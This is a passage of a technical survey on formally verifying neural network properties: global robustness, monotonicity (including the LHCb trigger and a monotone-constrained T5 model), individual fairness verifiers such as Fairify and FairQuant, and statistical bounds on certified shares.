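The ACAS Xu result is weaker than it looks because its domain contains only encounters in which the intruder is distant and much slower, about 0.02% of the input space. TwoSafe also found no input in that domain that reaches the required confidence. If none exists, the result holds only because it applies to no inputs. TwoSafe did find such inputs for the other networks.

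### Splitting on the difference between two runs

When the bounds are too loose, an ordinary verifier splits the problem into cases by whether a ReLU is on or off. Fukuda and colleagues split instead by which of the two runs has the higher value at a given unit. In the example, this gives two cases, d1 ≥ d2 and d1 ≤ d2. In the first case, the second ReLU adds between 0 and d1 − d2 to the difference d1 + d2, so the total lies between d1 + d2 and 2·d1. In the second, the total lies between 2·d1 and d1 + d2. None of these expressions exceeds 0.2 in absolute value, so a single split gives the exact answer.

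| Method, applied to the example at ε = 0.1 | Limit on the change in output | Share of the square exempted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate zonotopes, subtracted | 0.7 | 80.5% |
| Product of layer limits | 0.4 | 52% |
| Bounds on the difference | 0.3 | 40.5% |
| Bounds on the difference, after one split | 0.2 | 28% |

(The last column uses the asymmetric definition.)

Their verifier, SABRE, first runs RaVeN, an existing tool that bounds differences without splitting. Of 817 problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons, RaVeN solved 115 and SABRE solved another 204. Splitting on individual ReLUs solved at most 98 beyond RaVeN. On CIFAR-10 at the smallest ε, however, splitting on individual ReLUs solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5, perhaps because that network has many unstable ReLUs. About 60% of the problems remained unsolved, and more time would not necessarily solve them because SABRE is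 incomplete.

These problems use the first definition, bounded output change, and most are not global in the usual sense. For images, Fukuda and colleagues consider only pairs within a box around one chosen image, with a radius of at most 12/256. The proofs for the network with 9,518 neurons therefore cover only pairs near particular digits, not the whole input space. Only the ACAS Xu problems use the operating ranges from the original benchmark.

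### Confident errors

As with local certificates, none of the four definitions refers to the correct answer. Swapping the names "low" and "high" in the example network would change every answer, but every proof above would still hold. The guarantees therefore apply equally to confident errors and confident correct answers.

A global proof also does not stop the attack by Ghiasi and colleagues described earlier, because a natural-looking image can lie far inside a wrong class and get a high score for that class.

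A network can also be highly confident on an unfamiliar input. In VHAGaR's results, the most confident images in the data sets reached on average only 29 to 73% of the largest possible margin, depending on the network, so the most confident inputs are outside the data. Leino and colleagues hope that a model will abstain only on inputs unlike its data, but their training penalises abstention on training images and does not encourage it on other inputs.

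Softmax confidence has a further weakness, because it depends on the scale of the scores. Give the class "high" the score f − 1 and the class "low" the score 0 in the example network, and set τ to 0.9:

- With these scores, confidence never exceeds 73%, so both confidence-based definitions hold for every ε without covering a single input.
- If both scores are ten times larger, inputs more than 0.22 from the threshold reach 90%. The asymmetric definition then holds at ε = 0.1 and covers a large part of the square.
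- If they are a hundred times larger, a distance of 0.022 is enough for 90%, and even the symmetric definition fails.

All three versions give every input the same class. A developer could therefore pass a test at any fixed τ by shrinking the weights of the last layer. TwoSafe's check for an input that reaches the threshold would catch a network where no input does, but not one where only a few strange inputs do. VHAGaR's percentages do not have this problem, because the margin and its maximum scale together.

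The threshold τ is meaningful in practice only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and checking this requires labelled data. A developer who wants to rely on a global proof therefore also needs to measure what share of realistic inputs have confidence above τ and how often the model is wrong on those inputs.

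## Proofs of monotonicity

A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature, with all other features held fixed, never lowers the output. For a set of chosen features, the requirement is

for all x, x′: x′ ≥ x in the chosen features and x′ = x in all others ⇒ f(x′) ≥ f(x).

If the output should fall as a feature rises, one can reverse the feature's sign and use the same condition.

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an admissions model that prefers one student to an otherwise identical student with a higher score. For loans, it requires that the predicted risk of default never falls as the number of bankruptcies rises and never rises with income. In medicine, some quantities are monotone by definition. The probability that a patient dies within t days cannot fall as t grows, and *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical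 Presence Shift* (2025) uses a monotone network to model such probabilities.

Monotonicity also makes malware detectors harder to evade. Suppose that adding content to a program can only raise the values of the detector's features, and that the detector's score never falls when those values rise. An attacker then cannot hide a detected program by padding it with harmless content. The attacker has to remove something from the program, which may break the malware.

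Spot checks can miss violations of monotonicity. COMPAS is a dataset of criminal records from Florida that researchers use to predict whether someone will reoffend within two years. The predicted risk should never fall as any of four counts of earlier offences rises. Liu and colleagues found a network that behaved correctly for one person in the data when they varied each count alone, but predicted a higher risk for that person when several counts were lower at once.

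### Proof after training

A ReLU network is monotone in a feature exactly when its slope in that feature (the partial derivative) is never negative. The network is linear within each of its regions, so one could check the slope in every region, visiting them all as Xu and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues instead compute the smallest slope anywhere in the domain.

In a network with one hidden layer, each active ReLU contributes its input weight times its output weight to the slope. A mixed-integer program, with one 0-or-1 variable per ReLU, searches for the smallest slope among the combinations of active ReLUs that some input can produce. If this slope is zero or more, the network is monotone. The solver can stop early if it proves a lower bound of zero or more.

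In the example network, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the first ReLU is active everywhere in the square except at the corner (0, 0), and it adds 1 to the slope in x2. The second is active only where x1 > x2, and it adds −1. The slope in x2 is therefore 0 where x1 > x2 and 1 where x1 < x2, so the network is monotone in x2.

Doubling the second ReLU's output weight gives ReLU(x1 + x2) + 2·ReLU(x1 − x2). Where x1 exceeds x2, the slope in x2 is then 1 − 2 = −1. For example, raising x2 from 0 to 1 at x1 = 1 lowers the output from 3 to 2.

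Monotonicity is easier to prove than global robustness. It is defined by comparing two runs of the network, but it can be checked from the sign of the slope at each input, so the verifier needs only one copy of the network. The proof doesn't require choosing a radius or confidence threshold. No inputs have to be exempted either, because a monotone classifier may still change its answer from "low" to "high" as a feature rises. A stack of monotone layers is also monotone, whereas multiplying Lipschitz constants layer by layer usually gives a loose bound.

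Ordinary training rarely produces a monotone network, so Liu and colleagues add a penalty for negative slopes. At each training step, they measure the slopes at 1,024 random points from the whole domain, not just at the training data. After training, they try to prove that the network is monotone. If the proof fails, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. They also had to add a small constant to the penalty, because without it the smallest slope always ended up slightly below zero.

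For deeper networks, they prove monotonicity separately for each pair of layers. This can fail when the whole network is monotone but some of its pairs are not, so the penalty applies to every pair.

### Monotonicity by construction

The other approach is to build a network that cannot violate monotonicity. If all weights are non-negative and the activation function never decreases, every layer is monotone. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces this idea to Archer and Wang (1993).

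With ReLUs, the restriction is severe because raising an input can only switch units on, so slopes can only grow. Such a network cannot represent a risk that rises and then levels off. It also cannot represent the example network, even though that network is monotone in both inputs, because raising x2 from 0 to 1 there adds 1 to the output at x1 = 0 but nothing at x1 = 1. A check of weight signs would also reject the example network, because x2 has a negative weight in the second ReLU. In one network that Liu and colleagues proved monotone, 42,972 of 100,000 paths from input to output had a negative product of weights.

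Older designs used bounded activations such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. These let a network level off, but they make it harder to train and unable to continue a rising trend beyond its data. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that ReLUs are enough if all weights are non-positive rather than non-negative. The sign reversals cancel over an even number of layers, so the network is still monotone. For instance, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises until x = 1 and then stays flat. Four such layers can approximate any monotone function.

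The final design drops the sign constraint on the weights. Each layer applies its positive weights to ReLU(x) and its negative weights to ReLU(−x). Since ReLU(−x) falls as x rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a rising function, so the layer is monotone for any weights.

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, use a Lipschitz constant to make a network monotone in chosen features. They limit the network's slope in each input to between −λ and λ, then add λ times each chosen feature to the output, so the slope in those features lies between 0 and 2λ. Similarly, adding x2 to the output of the altered example network, whose slope in x2 is never below −1, makes it monotone in x2.

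A monotone network can also help prove that another system is safe. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) trains monotone networks as barrier certificates, functions that separate a system's starting states from its unsafe ones and show that it never reaches the unsafe ones. A monotone function reaches its maximum over a box at the upper corner, so checking a few points can cover the whole box. This avoids the usual exponential growth in the number of checks, and the method certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables. However, the system itself must be monotone, which the user has to know from its physics, and every state above an unsafe one must also be unsafe.

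### Accuracy and proof time

Sartor and colleagues compared both approaches on standard datasets. In one, the task is to predict how many comments a blog post will receive, and models are scored by their error.

| Method | Route | COMPAS, accuracy | Loan default, accuracy | Blog comments, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Proof after training | 68.8% | 65.2% | 0.159 |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | Construction | 69.3% | 65.2% | 0.154 |
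| Lipschitz network plus linear term | Construction | 69.3% | 65.4% | 0.160 |
| Sartor and colleagues | Construction | 69.5% | 65.4% | 0.149 |

The differences are small, since 0.7 percentage points is about nine of the 1,235 people in Liu and colleagues' COMPAS test set. The choice of baseline matters more. Liu and colleagues reported only 67.3% accuracy on COMPAS for networks with non-negative weights, probably because they used ReLUs instead of sigmoids. Their own method was then the most accurate on all four of their datasets, but newer constructions have removed that advantage.

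A network that is monotonic by construction also needs no proof search. Liu and colleagues' search took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine for a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons, but they consider an exact solution impractical with about 1,000 on–off variables. Each time a proof fails, the network also has to be trained again. Proving monotonicity after training is still useful when the network's architecture is already fixed.

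### Security classifiers

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, combine the two steps in a loop. Their classifier adds up the scores of simple rules. In an example classifier that detects websites secretly mining cryptocurrency, one rule subtracts 1.99 if the site does not use WebAssembly (a format for fast-running code) and has at most one background thread. A verifier searches for two inputs that violate the property. If it finds a pair, training continues with the added constraint that the pair's scores must be in the right order. The loop ends when no violating pair exists or when no weights satisfy all the constraints.

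For Twitter spam accounts, the monotone features were chosen partly by how much evasion would cost. Accounts with many followers are expensive, so the spam score must never rise as the number of followers increases. A spammer who wants to lower the score through this feature then has to pay for more followers.

Monotonicity is not enough for features that an attacker can easily move in either direction. For example, the score must never fall as the share of tweets with links rises, but a spammer can lower that share by posting tweets without links. Chen and colleagues therefore verified four further properties. One requires that if the classifier is at least 98% confident that an account is spam, changing any single easy-to-change feature cannot change the classification.

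| Classifier | Spam accounts detected | False positives | Verified properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (a standard decision-tree method) | 87.0% | 2.3% | None |
| XGBoost with monotone constraints | 86.7% | 2.7% | Monotonicity |
| Chen and colleagues | 83.2% | 3.2% | Monotonicity |
| Chen and colleagues | 81.6% | 2.4% | All five |

For monotonicity alone, the specialised tree method does better than the loop. The loop is worthwhile for the other properties, which no earlier method in the comparison could guarantee. The loop's median training time ranged from 25 minutes on the smallest dataset to three days on the largest, compared with one minute for ordinary XGBoost.

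### The LHCb trigger

LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, studies particles that contain a beauty quark. Its trigger is the software that selects in real time which collisions to keep, and the data it discards cannot be recovered. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) reports that the trigger reduces the data from 4 terabytes per second to 10 gigabytes per second.

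Beauty particles typically fly about a centimetre before they decay. Kitouni and colleagues found that an unconstrained network learned to reject decays very far from the collision point, because most such candidates in the training data were background. But physicists particularly want to keep these decays, since they could come from unknown long-lived particles. Kitouni and colleagues therefore required the network's score to rise with displacement and momentum. The constrained network selected decays at a nearly uniform rate for lifetimes above a few picoseconds, but lost a few percent of the signal overall. The Lipschitz limit also ensures that small calibration errors cannot change the score much.

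LHCb adopted the architecture for the collider's current run, which began in 2022. The architecture performs better than the decision trees it replaced, according to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025).

The guarantee covers only the chosen features. In Delaney and colleagues' version, these were four of the nine inputs for two-particle candidates, and the particle's lifetime is not an input. *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trigger still selected fewer long-lived particles. More collisions now happen at once, and tracks from different collisions can combine into false decays with long apparent lifetimes, so training makes the networks select against long lifetimes.

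In one simulated decay, the share of two-particle candidates selected fell by about 2.5 percentage points per picosecond of lifetime beyond 4 picoseconds. A training penalty on the link between score and lifetime reduced this decline to 1.1 points, and reduced the decline for three-particle candidates from 2.2 points to 0.7. Unlike the monotone architecture, the penalty provides no guarantee.

### Monotone but wrong

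A monotone model can still be inaccurate. It could overestimate every house price by $100,000, or predict the same price for every house. Monotonicity also doesn't constrain every comparison. On COMPAS, it orders two people's predicted risks only if one person's count is at least as high as the other's in every category of offence and they match in the nine other features.

Requiring monotonicity can also be a mistake. Kitouni and colleagues warn about features that always move in opposite directions in the data. If one always equals the negative of the other, the data conflict with a requirement that the output rise with both. Liu and colleagues expect monotonicity to improve accuracy only if it matches the real relationship, and no proof about the network can establish that it does.

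### Language models

In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) imposed monotonicity on parts of T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters. They constrained the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, but not attention, which combines information between tokens. After training the model on news summaries, they attacked it by replacing up to five tokens per article. The attack succeeded on 19% of 100 articles, compared with 63% for a model trained the same way without the constraint. Summary quality, measured by overlap with reference summaries, fell from 25.0 to 24.2.

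This result is experimental, with no certificate and no claim that the whole model is monotone. The attack follows the model's gradients to find harmful replacements, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the constraint weakens those gradients. The model may therefore be harder to attack by this method without being much more robust. A second attack, which put the same trigger text before every article, barely affected any of the models, so it doesn't show whether the constrained model is much more robust.

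Text also has no natural order, as incomes and particle momenta do. Cooper and colleagues want a prompt that mentions "severe side effects" to rank above one that mentions only "side effects", and they represent such rankings by fixed directions in the model's internal state. Even if these directions capture the intended meaning, the unconstrained attention layers can reverse the order before the model produces its answer.

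## Proofs of individual fairness

A classifier is individually fair if two people who differ only in protected attributes, such as race, sex or age, always get the same decision. Monotonicity lets a feature move the output in one direction, whereas individual fairness does not let a protected attribute change the decision at all. As a statement about pairs, it reads

for all x, x′: x′ = x in all unprotected attributes ⇒ class(x′) = class(x).

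Unlike robustness, this property can hold at every input without forcing a classifier to be constant. Changing an applicant's race never changes their income, so a chain of such changes cannot connect the whole input space.

In the example network, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), let x1 be a credit score between 0 and 1, and let x2 be a protected yes/no attribute with values 0 and 1. A bank approves an application if the output is at least 1.2. For x2 = 0 the output is 2·x1, so an applicant needs a score of at least 0.6. For x2 = 1 the output is x1 + 1, so an applicant needs only 0.2. The decision therefore depends on x2 for scores of at least 0.2 but below 0.6, which is 40% of the range. On the other 60% the network is provably fair, because the bank rejects everyone below 0.2 and approves everyone from 0.6 upwards. The network is monotone in x2, so the bias always favours applicants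 with x2 = 1.

### One person, all people, and groups

The local version of individual fairness concerns people similar to one given person. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with which a bank could give each customer a certificate of this property. The certificate states a radius ε such that everyone whose unprotected attributes are within ε of the customer's gets the same decision, whatever their protected attributes. To find ε, the program measures the distance to the nearest change of decision for each value of the protected attributes and takes the smallest. In the example, an applicant with a score of 0.9 is 0.3 above the threshold for x2 = 0 and 0.7 above the one for x2 = 1, so ε is 0.3. An applicant with a score of 0.4 cannot get a certificate, because the decision already depends on x2.

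Banks usually keep their models secret. FairProof therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets customers check the calculation without seeing the network's weights. The bank must also commit to its weights in advance, so it cannot use a different model for each customer. On German credit data, a certificate took about 1.17 minutes to generate and 43.5 kilobytes to store, but the networks were tiny, with hidden layers of eight and two neurons, for example.

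A customer's certificate covers only people similar to them, whereas the global version, defined at the start of this section, covers everyone. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) measured the difference on census data, counting people as similar if their numerical attributes differed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. It certified local fairness for 89% of the data, but global fairness in only 7% of the partitions of the input space, where each partition is one combination of categorical attributes, such as occupation and marital status. At a tolerance of 0.03, the figures were 100% and 66%.

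Group fairness instead compares averages, such as the approval rates of men and women, so it depends on who applies. It neither implies individual fairness nor follows from it. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 among applicants with x2 = 0, and from 0 to 0.4 among those with x2 = 1. The example network then approves half of each group, even though it is individually unfair. A network that approves every score of at least 0.6 is individually fair, but it would approve half of the applicants with x2 = 0 and none of those with x2 = 1.

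### Libra, Fairify and FairQuant

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) presented Libra, which works backwards from the decisions. It computes the set of inputs that lead to each decision, drops the protected attribute from both sets, and checks whether they overlap. In the example, at every score below 0.6 some applicants are rejected, and at every score from 0.2 upwards some are approved. The overlap, from 0.2 to 0.6, is exactly the unfair range.

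Doing this for every combination of ReLU states would take too long, so Libra first splits the input space into cells. It splits only along unprotected attributes, so two people who differ only in protected attributes stay in the same cell. A cell needs no further analysis if only one decision is possible in it. Libra keeps splitting the other cells until few enough ReLUs remain undecided, and sets aside any that would become too small. It then groups the remaining cells by their pattern of ReLU states and analyses each group separately, so the analysis can run on many processors at once.

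The results are exact where the analysis finishes, but it often does not finish. With a 13-hour time limit on census data, Libra covered the whole input space for a network with 10 hidden neurons, 89% for one with 20, and 37% for one with 40.

Urban and colleagues also tested whether Libra detects bias they had planted. They built a credit data set in which age made no difference, then gave bad ratings to some people aged 60 or over who asked for more than €1,000. For loans above that amount, the median network trained on the altered data was biased on 23.4% of the input space, compared with 6.7% for the median network trained on the fair data. Training on fair data was therefore not enough to make a network fair.

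Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, took a different approach, in three steps:

- Fairify divides the input space into a fixed number of partitions, from 201 to 16,000 depending on the data.
- In each partition, it removes the neurons that it can prove are always off there. This often shrinks the network by more than half.
- It passes two copies of the smaller network to an SMT solver, a general program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. A solution here is a pair of people whom the network treats unequally.

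If the solver has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify also removes neurons that were never active in 1,000 simulated runs. Removing them can change the network's behaviour, so the proof holds only for the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying that version instead.

The evaluation of Fairify covered 25 networks, most of them from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share models. Without partitioning and pruning, the solver settled only one within 30 hours. In 30 minutes per network, Fairify refuted the fairness of 19 and left six undecided. With more time and smaller partitions, it refuted three more. It proved no network fair on its whole input space, though it proved many partitions fair, including 199 of 201 for one credit network.

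A single unfair pair is enough to refute fairness, and almost every trained network seems to have one, so the share of people whom a network treats fairly is more informative. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) computes a lower bound on this share. For each cell of the input space, the tool fixes the protected attribute at each of its values in turn and bounds the output with the symbolic intervals of ReluVal, the verifier described earlier. The cell is fair if the bounds guarantee that both groups get the same decision, and everyone in it is treated unfairly if they guarantee opposite decisions. Otherwise, the tool halves the cell along the attribute that most influences the output.

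In the example, splitting the range of x1 into quarters proves the top quarter fair, because both groups get approval there. The quarter from 0.25 to 0.5 is entirely unfair, and the other two are undecided. Each time the pieces are split in half again, the undecided share drops by half, and the certified share approaches 60%.

Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant with Fairify on 32 networks, including the 25 from Biswas and Rajan. Besides COMPAS, they used data for predicting whether a bank's client will accept an offer (Bank), whether a borrower is a credit risk (German), and whether someone earns over $50,000 (Adult). Each range in the table gives the lowest and highest results across the networks.

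| Data, protected attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Fairify: time | Fairify: certified | FairQuant: time | FairQuant: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 8 | 18–300 | 12–35 minutes | 1–77% | 0.4–71 seconds | 84–96% |
| German, age | 5 | 9–124 | 4–33 minutes | 0–99% | 0.3–32 seconds | 33–99.8% |
| Adult, gender | 12 | 10–200 | 30–36 minutes | 0–0.6% | 0.9 seconds–8 minutes | 19–91% |
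| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 17 minutes or more; three runs failed | 0–80% | 0.01–101 seconds | 97–98% |

FairQuant found unfair pairs in all 32 networks, so none of them is individually fair for everyone. It was fast on COMPAS even with 10,000 neurons, probably because COMPAS has only six inputs and FairQuant splits inputs rather than ReLUs. Some of its advantage over Fairify may come from being written in C rather than Python, and from the test machine's small memory (4 gigabytes), which Fairify exhausted on the two largest networks.

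The certified shares are lower bounds and can be far below the true shares. On Bank, German and Adult, FairQuant never proved a whole cell unfair. For the Adult network with 19% certified, the true share could therefore be anything from 19% to just under 100%. FairQuant classified the entire input space as fair or unfair only on COMPAS, where it proved about 2% unfair.

Kim and colleagues also tried the robustness verifier α,β-CROWN. With the whole input space as the perturbation region, the verifier could succeed only if the network gave everyone the same decision, so they used self-composition, with one copy of the network for each group. The verifier then found counterexamples within seconds, but it stopped at the first one and did not measure how much of the space was fair.

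Counterexamples can still help developers repair a network. In *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use them to find the neurons that react most strongly to the protected attribute, then adjust those neurons' weights. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) objects that tools such as Fairify treat all counterexamples alike, so a developer cannot tell which matter most.

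### Training for provable fairness

Khedr and Shoukry train networks to be fair by adding a penalty for unequal treatment. One version of the penalty considers only people similar to those in the training data. The global version uses an upper limit on the difference between the network's outputs for any two people, similar or not, so the limit reaches zero only if the network's output is constant. The penalty therefore needs a small weight, and a complete verifier checks the trained network. The table gives results for the global penalty, where two people count as similar if they differ only in the protected attribute.

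| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty | Partitions certified, ordinary training | Partitions certified, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55% | 82.33% | 1.77% | 97.86% |
| German | 75.30% | 72.66% | 14.81% | 92.59% |
| COMPAS | 68.30% | 65.08% | 47.22% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.60% | 84.90% | 34.16% | 70.10% |

Accuracy falls by two to three percentage points. This loss is larger than it seems, because a network can score well on such data without learning much. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports 75.4% accuracy on the same census data for an untrained network.

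Zhang and Sun start from such untrained networks, whose weights are random and close to zero. Fairify proved all six of these networks fair, taking 2 to 38 minutes for each. During training, Zhang and Sun randomly replace people's protected attributes with other values, at a rate chosen so that the attribute's influence on each update should cancel out on average. This added only about 2% to the training time. Average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.2%, but accuracy on COMPAS fell from 72.5% to 67.8%.

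Changing the protected attribute of each person in the test data did not change any of the trained networks' decisions. With ordinary training, changing the gender on law school records changed the prediction for 74% of people.

Zhang and Sun's proof does not support their conclusion that the trained networks are guaranteed to be fair and need no further verification. In their main theorem, they claim only that a network is "expected" to be fair after an update, and their argument relies on a linear approximation for small steps. Small deviations could build up over thousands of updates and change decisions near the threshold. The evidence that the trained networks are fair is therefore a test on a finite set of people. An obvious next step would be to run Fairify or FairQuant on the networks.

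### Proxies for the protected attribute

Leaving the protected attribute out of the input is a much simpler way to satisfy the exact definition. The network then cannot treat two people differently because of that attribute, so no proof is necessary. However, Urban and colleagues point out that a lender's model without race as an input can still discriminate by ZIP code, and one without gender can use first names. A proof of individual fairness does not rule out such discrimination either, because it compares only people with the same ZIP code.

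Urban and colleagues handle a proxy such as ZIP code by declaring it protected as well, so that the verifier also compares people from different ZIP codes. This works for proxies that someone has thought of, but a combination of harmless-looking attributes can also reveal race. Protecting a proxy can also rule out legitimate uses of it.

Proofs are more useful when a model's use of the attribute is justified in some cases. For example, a lender might consider age only for large loans to older people. Libra can then show where age affects the decision, but a person must judge whether it should. On COMPAS data, Libra also showed that predicted risk depended on the number of earlier offences, as expected.

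### Which people count as similar

The exact definition also doesn't cover two people who differ in race and by one dollar of income. Biswas and Rajan therefore allow small differences in other attributes, such as five years of age. This requirement is stricter than it looks, because small differences can again be chained together. If a man of 20 must get the same decision as a woman of 25, and she must get the same decision as a man of 30, and so on, then age cannot affect the decision at all.

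The same applies to the relaxed version in *CertiFair*, which allows small differences in all numerical attributes. If it holds throughout a partition, none of these attributes can influence the decision there. Khedr and Shoukry certified every partition for Adult with 82.34% accuracy, so that network must rely entirely on categories such as occupation. On Law School, accuracy fell from 87.60% to 79.92%, perhaps because grades and test scores matter more there.

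Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, avoid this by limiting how much the output can differ between similar people, as in the first definition of global robustness. Scores can still rise gradually with income, but the decision can change at the threshold. Benussi and colleagues also learn the measure of similarity from data, so nobody has to set a tolerance for each attribute by hand. But if the data reflect past discrimination, the learned measure may too. Yadav and colleagues leave the choice to an expert in the field, so the guarantee depends on that expert's judgement.

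### Combinations that match no real person

The verifiers consider every combination of attribute values within the permitted ranges. For one German credit network, this gives more than 435 trillion possible people, while the data set has 1,000. One unfair pair that Biswas and Rajan print is two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. A network could fail verification because of such cases even if it treats every real applicant fairly.

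A complete proof would avoid this problem, since it would cover all real people, but no network in the comparison has one. The certified shares have the problem because they give every combination equal weight. In the example, 40% of the range is unfair, but a bank whose applicants all have scores above 0.6 would never treat two of them unequally. The share can also make a network look better than it is. On COMPAS, FairQuant found about 2% of the input space unfair, while changing the recorded race of real people in Zhang and Sun's test data changed the decision for about 10% of them. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough.

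Biswas and Rajan let developers restrict a proof to a chosen population, such as people in sales with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. Libra can weight its results by how common each combination of attributes is, and Kim and colleagues say that FairQuant could easily do the same. This requires a reliable estimate of the distribution, and the resulting share holds only while applicants follow that distribution.

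## Statistical evidence: from sampled certificates to a population of inputs

A random sample is enough to estimate what share of realistic inputs a verifier would certify, even without a formula for how inputs are distributed. The population could be all photographs that a particular camera will take. One draws n inputs from it at random, tries to certify each, and counts the successes.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the certified share of n independently drawn inputs exceeds that of the population by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% gives t = √(ln 20/(2n)), which is 0.0122 for n = 10,000. If a verifier certifies 6,500 of 10,000 inputs, the certified share of the population is therefore at least 63.8%, with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the certified accuracy of 66.04% in the first section implies at least 64.8% for new images from the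 same source.

The number of sampled inputs needed does not depend on their dimension, because each one is simply counted as certified or not. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) likewise run a local verifier on a random sample, and the sample size they need does not depend on the number of classes or the learning algorithm either. Unlike a division into cells, a sample only bounds the share of inputs that lack certificates and cannot identify which unseen inputs those are.

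Hoeffding's inequality is looser than necessary for yes/no results, whose counts follow a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses this distribution exactly. Its lower limit is about 64.2%, the population share at which 6,500 or more successes would have a probability of 5%. The improvement is small here but large when failures are rare.

Suppose the verifier certifies all n sampled inputs. If a share p of the population lacks certificates, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is at least 5% for p up to about (ln 20)/n, or roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 10,000 inputs and no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 1.2%.

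Showing that at most one input in a billion fails therefore requires certifying three billion inputs without a failure. At one second per input, this would take 95 years. At the speed of Leino and colleagues' Lipschitz-trained network, it would take about 33 hours, but that network is far from certifying every input.

### No failures, few failures, few inputs with failures

Call a changed input a failure if it lies in the perturbation region but gets a different class from the original. Three claims about failures are easy to confuse:

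- **No failure in the region.** This is a local robustness certificate. It concerns one input and every permitted change.
- **Few failures in the region.** A random permitted change to one input rarely alters its class. This is probabilistic robustness.
- **Few inputs whose region contains a failure.** Most of the population is locally robust. A random sample of certificates supports this claim.

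The classifier that calls a 784-pixel image "bright" if its mean brightness is above 0.5 shows how much the first two claims can differ. Suppose a grey image has a mean of 0.48 and each pixel can change by up to 0.1. An attacker can push the mean above 0.5 by raising every pixel by slightly more than 0.02. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they do this with a probability of only about 10⁻²², and no feasible number of random tests would reveal the failure.

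Accepting a few failures allows larger regions. For one MNIST network, *PROVEN* (2018) certified radii about 45% larger on average when the guarantee had to hold with 99.99% probability rather than in the worst case.

Several measures combine a share of the region with a share of the population. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, describes the simplest, which averages probabilistic robustness over the population. Mu and Lim (2025) propose one such average, tower robustness, in *Get Global Guarantees*. It is the probability of a correct answer when both the input and the change to it are random. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, average over the images of one class at a time and measure how often the score for that class changes by less than a set amount.

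The cumulative robustness curve in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the share of inputs separate from the share of failures within each input's region. For each threshold t, it gives the proportion of inputs for which failures make up at most a fraction t of the region.

| Measure | Quantity | Data and largest change per pixel | Result |
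|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy with Hoeffding's bound | Share of inputs with a correct class and no failure | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | At least 64.8% |
| Cumulative robustness curve | Share of inputs with few failures | Generated handwritten characters | About 95% at t = 10⁻⁵, 86% at 10⁻¹⁰, 74% at 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Tower robustness | Average share of correct answers in the region | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Over 90.6% for the best network |
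| gRoMA | Average share of the region where the score changes by less than 0.07 | CIFAR-10, 0.04 | 99.52% to 99.91%, depending on the class |

The high averages are consistent with the much lower certified accuracies, because a certificate requires the right answer under every change, while tower robustness requires it only under most random ones. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the first section was 35.49%, though for a different network. Mu and Lim prove that certified accuracy cannot exceed tower robustness.

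The bound on tower robustness comes from testing random changes around each image. An exact binomial test with error rate α decides whether at most a share κ of these changes cause errors. If a share s of images passes, tower robustness is at least (1 − κ)(s − α)/(1 + α). With the default of 0.1 for both κ and α, this formula cannot exceed 74% even if every image passes, so the 90.6% must come from smaller values. The formula also treats the share of test images that pass as the population share. Correcting for this with Hoeffding's inequality would lower the result by up to 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 images.

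The cumulative robustness curve involves probabilities far too small to measure by ordinary sampling, so Li and colleagues use multi-level splitting. The program generates random changes, keeps the 10% that come closest to changing the class, produces new changes from them, and repeats. Fifteen stages reach an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Running this on all 800 inputs would take too long, so the program runs it on 60 and uses regression to predict the results for the rest. They adapt PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, which guarantees an estimate within a chosen error at a chosen confidence. Hoeffding's inequality provides that guarantee for measured values, but not for predictions from a regression. Even with exact values, 800 inputs would leave a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points.

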